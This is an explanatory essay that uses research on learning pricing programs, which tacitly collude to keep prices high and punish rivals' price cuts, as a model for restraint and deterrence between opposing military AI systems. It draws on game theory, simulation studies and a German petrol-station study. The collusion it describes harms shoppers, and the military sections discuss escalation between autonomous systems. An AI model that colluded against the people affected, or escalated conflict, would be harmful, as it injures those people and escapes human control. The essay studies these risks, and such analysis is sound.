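# Tacit collusion between pricing algorithms as a model for deterrence between opposing military AI systems

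## The shared logic of price restraint and military deterrence

Tacit collusion means that rivals keep prices high without any agreement or communication. Economists usually reserve the term for cases in which the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. In these cases, each seller could win customers by charging a little less but refrains because a price war would follow. Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect that the response would leave it worse off. Both rely on expected retaliation, and since about 1960 game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have analysed both with much the same mathematics.

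The comparison now also applies to software, because many sellers leave their prices to programs that learn from market data. In 2019, researchers set two copies of a simple learning program against each other in a simulated market. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, each copy learned by trial and error, without being programmed to retaliate, to answer a price cut with a far larger one, and prices stayed high.

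Armed forces are also giving software a larger role in their decisions. Shoppers lose when pricing programs learn not to compete, but most people would welcome it if opposing military systems learned not to fight. No study appears to have tested directly whether they would, so the case rests on inference from pricing, which is only as good as the similarity between the two games.

### Why two shops might both hold back

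Two shops sell the same thing, and each chooses a high or low price without seeing the other's choice. The table gives made-up profits, with the row shop's profit first in each cell.

| | Rival keeps the high price | Rival undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the high price | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Undercut | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever its rival does, a shop earns more by undercutting. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the rival's price is high, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival's price is low. In a one-round game, both shops therefore undercut and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept their prices high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The pair of low prices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither shop can gain by changing only its own price, and the low price is the competitive price. Threats can't change this because there is no later round in which to carry them out.

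The same table describes two armed rivals if "hold fire" replaces the high price and "attack" replaces undercutting. Political scientists have often analyzed military rivalry this way. Fearon, in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, lists arms levels and force structures among the issues that scholars have treated as prisoner's dilemmas.

In a repeated game with no known last round, the same two players keep meeting, and each can base its current choice on what the other did before. A deviation is a departure from the shared pattern of restraint, such as a price cut or an attack. A punishment is a response that lowers the deviator's later payoff. A player using a trigger strategy cooperates until someone deviates, then punishes, either for a time or forever.

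Whether the threat works depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, measures this as the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Impatience and any chance that the relationship will end both lower δ.

Let C be the payoff per round from mutual restraint, D the one-round payoff from deviating, and P the payoff per round under a punishment that never stops. A player who holds back for ever gets

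C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A player who deviates now gets D once and P ever after:

D + δP + δ²P + … = D + δP/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ D − δD + δP, and rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

With the shops' numbers, C = 3, D = 5 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A shop that deviates gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.5, the weights on the later rounds (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on) add up to 1, the same as the weight on today, so the gain and the loss cancel.

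If the punishment is instead a war that badly hurts the deviator, with P = −20, the threshold falls to 2/25, or 0.08. The temptation is still 2, but the loss is now 23 a round, so even a player who gives the next round only a twelfth of the weight of the current one would hold back. Harsher punishment therefore makes restraint easier to sustain. In the model it does no harm, because if the threat works, nobody deviates and the punishment never happens. But real players misread each other, and a punishment triggered by mistake then means a loss of 23 a round instead of 2.

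The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for that year's economics prize, gives the textbook market case. Several identical firms sell the same product, and customers buy only from the cheapest. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price takes the whole market for one round, after which every firm sells at cost and makes no profit. With n firms, the monopoly price can be sustained if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n. Two firms need a discount factor of 0.5 and ten need 0.9, which is one reason firms in crowded markets rarely collude. The same theory implies that cooperation is also harder when players interact rarely or see each other's moves late.

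A known last round undermines cooperation even more. Both players would deviate in that round because no punishment can follow. Restraint in the round before would then earn no reward, so both would deviate there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. However, if each player is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs, cooperation can last until near the end of a long but finite game.

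### Would the punisher go through with it?

A threat deters only if the rival believes it, so the punisher must want to carry it out when the time comes. Once the two shops no longer trust each other, each shop's best reply to the other's low price is a low price of its own, so punishing gives up no profit that the shop could still have kept. Subgame perfection, game theorists' strict version of this test, requires that no player would ever gain by dropping a punishment or by failing to punish another player who dropped one.

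A seller in a ruinous price war can close, which more or less stops its losses, but a country under missile attack cannot leave. States can therefore inflict losses as severe as those in the war with P = −20, in a way that sellers cannot. However, the state doing the punishing usually suffers as well. If it would lose 5 by giving way after an attack and 20 by fighting back, it would rather give way, and a rival that can work this out has little to fear.

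The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes the same distinction with a game in which two countries may mobilise over territory. If war is the worst outcome for both, the game is Chicken, in which a country does best to back down when the other is sure to mobilise. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma like the shops' only if backing down is worse than war. The similarity between pricing and deterrence therefore depends on a judgment about the stakes, which will differ between disputes.

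The classic remedy is commitment. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) shows that a deterrent threat has to be a conditional one. A player who simply commits to a harsh move in advance achieves nothing by it; the commitment must be to do harm if the other side moves, and to refrain otherwise. Nor does retaliation have to be certain. Let q be the chance that an attack brings retaliation. Attacking then pays (1 − q)D + qP on average, and holding back pays C, so the threat deters when

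q ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

This is the same fraction as before, except that the probability of retaliation replaces the weight placed on the future. At P = −20, an 8% chance of retaliation is enough to deter. Schelling described such threats as ones that "leave something to chance."

Although the algebra is the same, price restraint and deterrence by commitment depend on different conditions. The shops hold back only if they expect to meet again. Deterrence by commitment works even in a single round, provided that one player has bound itself beforehand. The pricing experiments study repetition, whereas nuclear deterrence relies heavily on commitment, and evidence about either mechanism is only indirect evidence about the other.

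A leader can commit to a threat by handing the decision to a machine. Defence in Depth's *AI Arms and Influence* (2019) imagines a leader who switches on a strategy machine and gives up the power to intervene. This threat leaves something to chance, and it ought to make an enemy hesitate, unless the enemy has switched on a machine of its own. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that autonomy may make threats more credible but may also weaken reassurance. Deterrence depends on an adversary believing that good behaviour will go unpunished, and the adversary may doubt whether anyone can call the machine off. In the formula, this doubt lowers C, the expected value of holding back. If C falls from 3 to 2 and the shops' other numbers stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

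### Restraint is only one of the possible outcomes

Meeting the condition does not guarantee restraint. If each shop expects the other to undercut forever, its best response is to do the same, so constant conflict is an equilibrium at any discount factor. If the players are patient, taking turns to undercut, for an average payoff of 2.5 each, is also an equilibrium. According to the folk theorem, when players care about their long-run average payoff, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself can arise in some equilibrium. For the two shops, these outcomes range from permanent price war to perfect collusion and include many that favour one shop over the other.

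This means the theory allows many outcomes. In *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, a paper for an American workshop on preventing nuclear war, Wilson (1987) warned that the parties to a policy dispute can "construct models to justify nearly any prediction". The inequality can show that two military systems could restrain each other, but not that they will.

Mistrust can determine which equilibrium the players reach, even when they would all prefer peace. In another of the Academy's examples, two countries get 4 each from peace and 2 each from war; a country that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3 and the neighbour gets 0. Neither has reason to attack a rival it trusts to stay peaceful, but attacking becomes the better choice once a country believes the chance that the other will attack is above one in three. Schelling illustrated the problem with a householder who meets an armed burglar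 at night. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because the other might.

Schelling argued that rivals who cannot talk can still settle on one pattern out of many by converging on whatever stands out. He put puzzles to informal samples of people and found them surprisingly good at this. When asked to name heads or tails and match an unseen partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. When told to meet a stranger in New York without arranging a place or time, a majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Limits in war follow the same rule. In the Second World War, "no gas" held largely without a formal bargain, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions of how much and against whom. The line between atomic and other weapons held in Korea for a similar reason. CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, adds neutron bombs and anti-satellite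 weapons as areas of apparent tacit restraint.

These cases are better evidence than the puzzles, as Schelling said of gas and Korea. They also show that human rivals can draw on shared maps, history and a sense of the obvious, whereas a program that starts from nothing has to find its pattern in the payoffs.

### From cartels to arms races

The comparison between markets and war dates from the beginning of deterrence theory. Schelling listed both price wars and threats of war as games that mix conflict with mutual dependence, and he thought his conclusions about limited war held for restrained competition in every field. Economists studying firms supplied much of the precise treatment of repeated interaction that his account lacked.

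Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, recast the cartel as a problem of policing. Any member who can break the agreement in secret gains by it, so the others must be able to detect price cuts before they can punish them. If rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one secret discount, a seller who gives it to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being found out, and one who gives it to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Collusion should therefore hold better against many small buyers than against a few large ones. It should hold best against governments, which open sealed bids in public and so expose every price cut. Where detection is poor, Stigler reasoned, a cartel has to keep its price close to the competitive level so that members gain little by cheating. In the formula, this means reducing D − C because the cartel cannot rely on P.

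Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) gave the general argument for trigger strategies. If players give enough weight to future payoffs, the threat of returning to the one-round equilibrium can sustain outcomes that are better for all of them. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) shifted attention from perfectly rational players to simple rules. In his computer tournaments, a rule called tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the rival's last move, performed well. This result is closer to learning programs than earlier work was, because tit-for-tat needs no theory of the opponent.

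Scholars of international relations quickly adopted these tools. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) compared tacit bargaining with unilateral restraint and formal negotiation as ways of easing an arms race. They list more obstacles than Stigler does: poor intelligence, but also deliberate misrepresentation and difficulty in interpreting the other side's actions and controlling one's own forces.

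Wilson made the most explicit comparison, describing price wars as the credible threat that sustains collusion. He noted that a noisy signal can start one as easily as a real breach. But he called the market a "partial analogy" and doubted that positive findings would carry over to politics. He thought the market was more useful for refuting general claims, because a supposed law of deterrence that fails even among firms is not a general law.

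Some of his reasons bear directly on pricing programs. When firms fight, customers benefit and efficient producers survive, but war has no comparable benefits. Also, a firm that sees its competitor build a large plant will often do best to build a smaller one, whereas a state that sees its rival arm will usually arm more. Results about factories may therefore mislead when applied to arms. Prices, which the learning programs set, are a better match because in many markets one seller's price cut makes a cut by the other more attractive.

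Wilson also described two firms that add capacity in small steps. Each can stop at a level both expect and resume building only if the other does. Large, one-off commitments don't allow this kind of response. He could not say how the firms would find the stopping point without talking to each other.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Conflict includes military escalation, and collusion includes pricing algorithms that drive up prices. The paper defines collusion as cooperation that people do not want, and conflict as a failure to achieve cooperation that they do want. It notes that willingness to punish is often critical to sustaining cooperation, but that vengefulness is a crude way to sustain it. It does not consider whether the collusion that worries competition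 authorities might be useful between opposing militaries.

The more familiar lesson from markets is a warning. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares battlefield escalation between AI systems to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9% in five minutes and trading algorithms made the fall worse. Both involve programs that respond quickly to each other. The theory so far does not settle whether such programs will escalate or remain stable.

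### What opposing systems might decide

Lonergan groups current and near-term military uses of AI into intelligence analysis, decision support (which can extend to delegating decisions), weapons such as drones, and cyber operations. AI could later be used in nuclear command and control too, though US legislators introduced a bill in 2023 to require human oversight there.

Some of these decisions resemble setting a price more than others. Decisions about whether to probe a rival's network, jam a radar or send a patrol drone across a disputed line recur often, with modest stakes and a chance to respond next time, so the repeated game fits them fairly well. It fits a nuclear launch badly, because there may be no next round and a disarming strike would destroy the victim's means of retaliating.

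For the decisions that do repeat, the comparison raises two questions. The first is whether opposing systems could reach restraint without communicating. The inequality describes when restraint can last, but not how two learners would get there. Much may depend on how they learn. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that two programs end up at the competitive price in a standard two-seller market if they consistently avoid any choice that their experience shows to be worse than another, whatever the rival does. The high price in the shops' table is such a choice. The paper also notes that spontaneous cooperation would be highly desirable outside markets, for example in autonomous navigation, but leaves open what would bring it about.

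The other question is whether threats would maintain the restraint. The inequality does not include fear, so a threat could deter a program that feels none. A program that maximises its long-run payoff will avoid a punishment that lowers that payoff, provided that it has encountered the punishment in training or can predict it. This proviso is a serious one for war, where the worst punishments exist only in simulation. Some writers doubt that deterrence means much between machines. Defence in Depth observes that two opposing machines would not feel fear or intimidation as people do, and *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that existing theories do not apply to machines because they rest on human rationality, perception and signalling.

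Stable peace between two military systems would not by itself show that they deter each other, because restraint can have other causes. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), an audit of pricing programs, a real punishment scheme has to respond to departures from the expected path, track the opponent it is meant to discipline, and make deviating unprofitable. An experimenter could apply the same test to military systems by making one side attack in a simulation, observing how the other responds, and checking whether the attack left the attacker worse off. Two systems that merely happened not to fight would look just as peaceful before the test, but the attacker would gain from attacking.

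## Two learning programs in a simulated market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this kind on pricing programs. The economists let two copies of a learning program compete in a simulated market until their behaviour settled, then forced one copy to cut its price and watched how the other responded. This is the 2019 experiment that Quanta Magazine described.

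The forced cut was needed because high prices alone would have been weak evidence of collusion. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) had simulated firms that choose how much to produce and can raise the price by producing less. The firms generally learned to restrain output, though usually not as much as a monopoly would. But firms with no memory of earlier rounds also learned to do this, even though they could not punish a deviation. Waltman and Kaymak called the result collusion, but Calvano and colleagues doubted the label because the programs might simply have failed to find their best strategy.

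### How the programs learn

Both programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-run payoffs for each action in each situation and updates it by trial and error. In the simulated market, each seller offered a slightly different product that cost 1 to make. Customers tended to choose the cheaper product, and some bought neither. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93.

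Each program chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, after seeing what both sellers charged in the last round. Those two prices can form 15 × 15 = 225 pairs, and the table has a cell for each pair combined with each price the program could choose next, or 3,375 cells in all. One cell, for example, holds the estimated value of charging 1.62 when both sellers charged 1.78 in the last round, counting the profits of all later rounds. The program has no information about customers or its rival's costs, and it treats the rival's last price as another fact about its surroundings.

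After each round, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this round + δ × best entry in the next situation).

The learning rate, α, determines how much one experience can change the estimate. In their main experiment, Calvano and colleagues set α to 0.15 and the discount factor, δ, to 0.95.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last round. The program's table values staying at 1.78 at 6.38 and cutting to 1.62 at 6.40. These entries are invented but realistic, since a seller that earns 0.32 in every round has a discounted total of 0.32/0.05 = 6.4. The program makes the cut. Under the paper's demand formula it earns about 0.35, compared with 0.32 if it had stayed at 1.78. The next situation is one in which its own last price was 1.62 and its rival's was 1.78. If earlier price wars have pulled the best entry for that situation down to 6.10,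 the update is

0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 6.10) = 6.36.

The price cut made money this round, but its value has fallen below the 6.38 for keeping the price unchanged. The next time both sellers have charged 1.78, the program will hold its price unless it is experimenting. The formula has no term for punishment, and the threat exists only as low values in the cells for situations that follow a price cut.

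Each program sometimes picks a price at random, because a program that always chose the highest entry would never learn the effects of other prices. The probability of a random choice in round t is e^(−βt), where β sets how quickly the experimenting fades. In the main experiment β was 4 in a million, so all choices were random at first, about two-thirds after 100,000 rounds, and about 2% after a million. Each program made roughly 250,000 random choices over a whole session, enough to visit each cell about 20 times by chance alone.

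A single Q-learning program in an unchanging environment is guaranteed to find the best strategy under certain conditions. Two programs that learn at the same time have no such guarantee, because each one's best strategy changes as the other learns. Calvano and colleagues therefore had to run the simulation and check afterwards what the programs had learned. They treated learning as complete when neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds.

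### Similar profits, many arrangements

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 sessions for each. Nearly all sessions settled. At the midpoint of the grid, this took 850,000 rounds on average.

The profit gain, Δ, measures average profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level. It ranged from 70% to 90% across the grid and was 85% in the main experiment. With the paper's demand formula, an 85% gain means a profit of about 0.32 per round, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly.

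The programs reached these profits in different ways. In 28% of the main sessions, both settled on the same constant price. In another 37%, each settled on a different constant price, and in the rest prices cycled, mostly over two rounds. The folk theorem allows many equilibria, and since the two programs were identical at the start, chance led different pairs to different arrangements. This variety causes problems later, when programs from different sessions meet.

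### What followed a forced price cut

For the test, the researchers forced one program to charge, for a single round, the price that would earn it the most that round. The other program kept following its learned rule, and the deviating program returned to its own learned rule in the next round.

In sessions that had settled at 1.78, the rival answered by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, and the size of the forced cut made little difference. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable once later rounds were counted, and on average they cost the deviating program 3–4% of its discounted profits. Under the demand formula, the best cut from 1.78 gains about 0.03 in one round. When both sellers charge 1.54, each earns about 0.25 instead of 0.32, so the first round of the price war alone costs more than twice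 what the cut gained.

The small forced cuts provide the best evidence that prices were not simply drifting back to their earlier level. After such a cut, both programs charged even less in the next round than the deviating program had just charged, whereas drifting prices would have started to rise at once. The deviating program lowered its price further as soon as it regained control, although its rival's last price was still high, so its table evidently already reflected the price war to come.

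Calvano and colleagues also found that settings with harsher first responses had higher profit gains, with a correlation of 0.76. This is consistent with threats holding prices up, but more thorough learning could have produced both the harsher punishments and the higher profits. Later studies, discussed below, challenge the claim that these price wars deter at all.

The researchers also checked whether each program's rule was the best possible reply to the other's. In about half the sessions, both rules were best replies, at least in the situations that arose in play. Across all sessions, the rules fell short of the best reply by an average of only 0.2% of long-run profit, so even a much cleverer program could have gained little by replacing one of the two and exploiting the other's high prices.

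Very few pairs passed the stricter test of subgame perfection, which also covers situations that never arose in play. Some of the learned punishments were therefore not worth carrying out, but a trained program carries them out anyway because it follows its table. This is a little like the leader who hands a threat to a machine, except that nobody planned the commitment. The commitment may also be temporary, because a program that is still learning may abandon a costly punishment after using it a few times.

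### What weakened the restraint

Calvano and colleagues changed the market in many ways. The table gives some of the profit gains they found.

| Change to the main experiment | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Later rounds count for much less (δ = 0.35) | 16% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Large random swings in demand | 70% |
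| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

Short-sightedness reduced collusion the most. A profit gain of 16% is close to competition, because rounding the competitive price up to the next available price would already produce 12%. In this market, permanent punishment could sustain the monopoly price only if δ were at least about 0.4, so the programs roughly followed the repeated-game condition. However, the profit gain began to fall well before δ got that low. It also rose slightly again at still lower values, which the researchers attributed to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning. For military systems, δ depends partly on how designers score success. A system rewarded only for the outcome of a single engagement would in effect have a δ of 0, even if the two countries expected a long rivalry.

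Taking away the programs' memory had a similar effect, with profits falling to only slightly above what rounding would produce. Waltman and Kaymak had found the opposite in their quantity game. Programs need memory to punish each other, so the fact that high prices largely disappeared without it is a large part of the case for reading the main result as collusion.

Adding sellers weakened restraint less than theory might suggest, and part of the weakening came from the learning method. A third seller expands the table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000, so the same amount of experimenting tries each cell fewer times. With more experimenting, three sellers reached a profit gain of about 75%. They also tended to punish for longer and more harshly than two sellers did.

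Unequal costs reduced profits but did not prevent coordination, and the less efficient seller got more than its share of the gain from coordinating. This is mildly encouraging for deterrence, since military rivals are seldom equal either. However, the weaker seller in the simulation could still start a price war, while a much weaker state may have no comparable way to hurt its rival.

Random entry and exit did more harm. In these sessions, a seller had a 0.1% or 0.01% chance of leaving the market each round, so it typically stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds. Even so, the programs' strategies were best replies to each other in fewer than 10% of sessions. Punishments were mild, and a sizeable share of deviations were profitable. Allies who join or leave a confrontation would change the game similarly, probably after far fewer than 1,000 encounters.

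In all these experiments, each program saw exactly what its rival had just charged. Swings in demand affected only sales, not the programs' view of each other's prices. Calvano and colleagues left open the harder case in which a rival cuts its price because its costs have fallen, and the other program cannot tell this cut from a deviation.

### When the programs take turns

Rivals often respond to each other's visible moves instead of acting at the same time. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, modelled this with two Q-learning programs that took turns setting prices. Each program could choose from seven prices and saw only its rival's current price. Of 1,000 runs, 667 ended with prices above the competitive benchmark and each program playing its best reply to the other. In 241 of those runs, the programs reached the price that maximised their joint profit.

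Klein then forced one program to cut its price in those 241 runs. A price war followed, the program lost more than it had gained from the cut, and the high price returned after a few rounds. In each run the price stayed low for a while and then jumped back. The jumps came at different times, so the average price across runs rose gradually.

With 25 prices to choose from, however, almost no runs ended in mutual best replies. The two programs undercut each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price, and then the undercutting began again. Within any run, the same program always made the jump, at a cost to itself and to the other's benefit. Average profits still stayed above the competitive benchmark.

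If a military confrontation settled into this pattern, tension would keep building and the same side would have to back down every time. A government seems unlikely to accept that. Armed forces also have far more than 25 options, but the number of options does not determine the outcome by itself. Calvano and colleagues' programs, which moved simultaneously, still had a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices.

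### Why the programs learned to forgive

Calvano and colleagues never observed permanent punishment, which much of the theory of collusion assumes. Their explanation lies in the random experimenting.

If both programs had adopted permanent punishment by round 100,000, one of them would deviate almost at once, because each still picks its price at random about two-thirds of the time. Both would then drop to the low price and stay there until random moves by both happened to end the punishment. Cooperation would hardly ever last, so the entries for cooperative prices would be low. A rule that restarts cooperation after a few rounds earns more under these conditions.

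The trained programs were indeed very forgiving. In 92% of sessions, all 225 possible pairs of prices eventually led back to the usual ones, including pairs that could arise only if both programs had deviated. The punishments were also milder than they could have been, since prices stayed above the competitive level even at the start of a price war. Calvano and colleagues point out that this outcome was not inevitable. The programs would have had less need to forgive if they had started to cooperate only after the experimenting had faded, but profits began to rise well before that.

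This result is attractive for military systems, where a mistake could trigger a ruinous punishment. The pricing programs learned to stop retaliating because their training included so many mistakes. It seems to follow that a military system trained in a simulation without accidental violations would be unlikely to learn when to stop. Designers who wanted the system to forgive accidents would have to include them in its training.

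The return to high prices also depended on the price war doing no lasting damage. Both sellers still had their products and customers, and the next round offered the same choices as before. By contrast, an air base destroyed in a retaliatory strike would not be rebuilt within seven rounds.

### The cost of learning by deviating

The programs learned to expect retaliation from the same random moves that led them to learn forgiveness, because some of those moves started price wars. Many thousands of the 250,000 random choices were price cuts, and each reduced profit for at most a few rounds.

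This is the first serious limit of the comparison with deterrence. Two military systems that met once a day would need almost 700 years to make as many random choices. A bigger problem is that a system destroyed after attacking can't learn from the result, as a seller can after starting a price war, and its country may not get a second try. Deterrence is supposed to work before anyone has been punished, but these programs held back only after being punished many times.

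This way of learning would hardly be practical even for real sellers. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that it would take several years or more if each round lasted only a few minutes.

Simulation studies usually let the programs experiment as much as they need, but *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) notes that this would cause substantial losses in a real market. According to *Artificial Collusion*, Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter for the firm's objective. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), programs built on neural networks learned to collude sooner than Q-learning in some runs. But even if learning were a thousand times faster, each side would still make about 250 random moves.

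A military system could conceivably run a few hundred trials of network probes or radar jamming, but what it learned might not apply to larger actions. Q-learning updates one cell of its table at a time, so trials of small deviations don't change the entries for large ones. A neural network does generalize from one case to another, but its estimate of the response to a major attack would be a guess based on responses to minor ones.

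### Could the systems learn in simulation?

Military systems would presumably try deviating in simulation, where an attack destroys nothing. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed only a few seconds of computing time per session. The researchers also mention AlphaGo, the Go program that trained against itself for weeks before it faced professional players.

But in Go, unlike in pricing, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a strong move learned against one opponent is usually strong against the next. Restraint requires two players to settle on the same arrangement, and different pairs may settle on different ones. If this carries over to war, self-play could be better at teaching machines to fight than at teaching them to hold back.

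Calvano and colleagues tested how well restraint carries over by rematching, or pairing a trained program with a new partner. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. As the programs kept learning, without random experimenting, profits recovered almost to the old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. The researchers concluded that training in simulation "may not be completely useless". *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* points out that the recovery still took tens of thousands of rounds at live prices.

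That audit also switched off learning, so that the programs could not adapt, and paired them with new partners. It measured the average price with the collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index fell from 0.669 for programs that had trained together to 0.134 for programs that had not.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Q-learning programs had fitted their rules so closely to their training rivals that collusion vanished outside the training environment, and further learning did not restore it. The two studies disagree about whether programs that did not train together can rebuild collusion, but both found that it breaks down when they first meet. This shared finding may matter more than the exact numbers, since *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, found little evidence that Q-learning is especially common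 in real pricing.

The breakdown temporarily lowers sellers' profits. Two military systems that had each learned restraint in their own country's simulator could meet for the first time in a crisis and might not recognise each other's patterns of behaviour. They would not have tens of thousands of rounds in which to adjust.

To avoid this, each side would need to train against a faithful copy of the other's system, but armed forces have every reason to keep their systems secret. Without a copy, the designers must write the enemy's responses into the simulator themselves. The system then learns to avoid provoking the retaliation its designers expect, and if they have underestimated the enemy's response, it will learn that attacking is worthwhile.

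*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* found that collusion could survive outside the training environment when the programs had a restricted set of strategies. A military equivalent might limit both systems to a few simple rules, such as answering an incursion in kind and then stopping. The two sides would have to arrive at compatible rules separately, as the belligerents did with "no gas". If they agreed on the rules instead, the restraint would no longer be tacit.

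## German petrol stations after pricing software arrived

Calvano and colleagues controlled the whole market, so they could force a price cut and watch the response. Researchers can't do that to real sellers and have to rely on observing prices. In the leading study of this kind, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined German petrol stations around 2017, when pricing software reportedly became widely available in Germany. Among stations that adopted the software, profit margins rose only at those with local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

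The German petrol market is the closest thing to a field test of what happens when both sides of a rivalry automate, but economists studying it had to infer almost everything about the software, including which stations used it.

### Working out which stations had the software

Petrol companies rarely disclose how they set prices, so in an earlier draft of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) searched minute-by-minute prices from 16,027 stations for 2016 to 2018 for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they ran a statistical test that compares the data before and after every possible week and picks the week with the sharpest difference.

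One sudden change in a station's pricing could have many causes, such as a new manager, so the economists counted a station as an adopter only if at least two aspects of its pricing changed within four weeks of each other. They found 3,323 adopters, about a fifth of all stations, and more than half of them changed in the spring or summer of 2017. At stations where the number of price changes shifted, it rose from 6 a day to 9 on average. Response time fell from 64 minutes to 54 at stations where it shifted.

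The accepted version dropped the size of price changes from its measures of adoption and added responses to oil-price shocks and to local weather, according to Clark and Ershov (2023), two of its authors. It required changes in two of the four measures, and the share of adopters was still about 20%.

Comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the software's effect, because adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, and a well-run station might both buy software and earn more. The economists therefore used an instrument, a variable that influences whether a station adopts but affects its margins in no other way. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had already adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption more likely by training staff and helping with costs, but it probably doesn't choose software because of conditions at a single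 station. When this share rose by 10 percentage points, a station's own chance of having adopted rose by about 6.5 points. As a check, the economists replaced this share with that of an unrelated brand, and the effect on margins disappeared.

The method would fail if headquarters changed something else at the same time. A brand that introduced software and also told its stations to stop following rivals' prices could produce the same results.

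### Margins rose where both stations adopted

The table shows estimates from the 2021 draft, in which the average margin over the wholesale price was about 8.3 cents a litre. The ranges follow from the draft's standard errors.

| Who adopted | Change in average margin (cents per litre) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A station with no rival in its postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| A station with rivals in its postcode | +0.9 | +0.5 to +1.3 |
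| One of the two stations in a postcode | −0.8 | −2.4 to +0.8 |
| Both stations in a postcode | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |

Comparing the first two rows tests whether the software only made stations better at predicting demand or following wholesale prices. If so, stations without rivals should have gained too. They showed no clear gain, which suggests that the software changed how stations competed. But the range for these stations is wide enough to include the gain at stations with rivals, so this test is weaker than it first appears.

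In two-station markets, the increase of 3.2 cents is 38% of the margin and adds €1.60 to the price of a 50-litre tank. The estimate has changed between versions. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) put it at 28%. Clark and Ershov give the accepted version's estimates as almost 40% in markets with two or three stations and about 15% for adopters in general. A notice for a talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30%. All of these fall within the table's range of about 10% to 66% of the margin, and the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

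One reason for the wide range is that few markets had two adopters. Of nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes in the 2021 draft, 780 had no adopter and 390 had only one. In 69, the second station adopted after the first, and in about 30 both seemed to adopt in the same month. In this last group, one station may have only been reacting to the other rather than using the software, but excluding the group did not change the results. The central finding is therefore based on about 70 to 100 small markets.

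*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of language models as sellers, cites work by Brown and MacKay showing that prices can rise for every seller even when only some adopt faster pricing technology. Assad and colleagues looked for this effect in Germany by checking the margins of stations whose rival had adopted pricing software, and found no clear change.

Two armed forces are unlikely to automate at the same time. If the German pattern carried over, a confrontation would change little while only one side had automated, so that period would be a poor guide to what would happen once the other side followed. The change that came once both petrol stations had adopted the software benefited both of them, but nothing in the data implies that armies would benefit too.

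### A slow rise and faster replies

In the 2021 draft, margins were 0.6 cents higher during the first six months after the second station in a market adopted pricing software, 1.2 cents higher in the next six and 3.9 cents higher after a year. Only the last increase was statistically significant at the 95% level, so the economists describe the effect as arriving after about a year, but the estimates are also consistent with a gradual rise that started sooner. Most stations adopted the software in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the economists could follow few markets for long after the first year.

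The delay helps to rule out the possibility that the programs were simply bad at competing, because margins should then have been high at first and fallen as the programs improved. The economists also compare the delay with the long training that Calvano and colleagues' programs needed. That comparison is loose, because a station that changes its prices nine times a day makes only about 3,300 changes in a year, a tiny fraction of the rounds in the simulations. The real programs may have learned from past data or worked quite differently from Q-learning.

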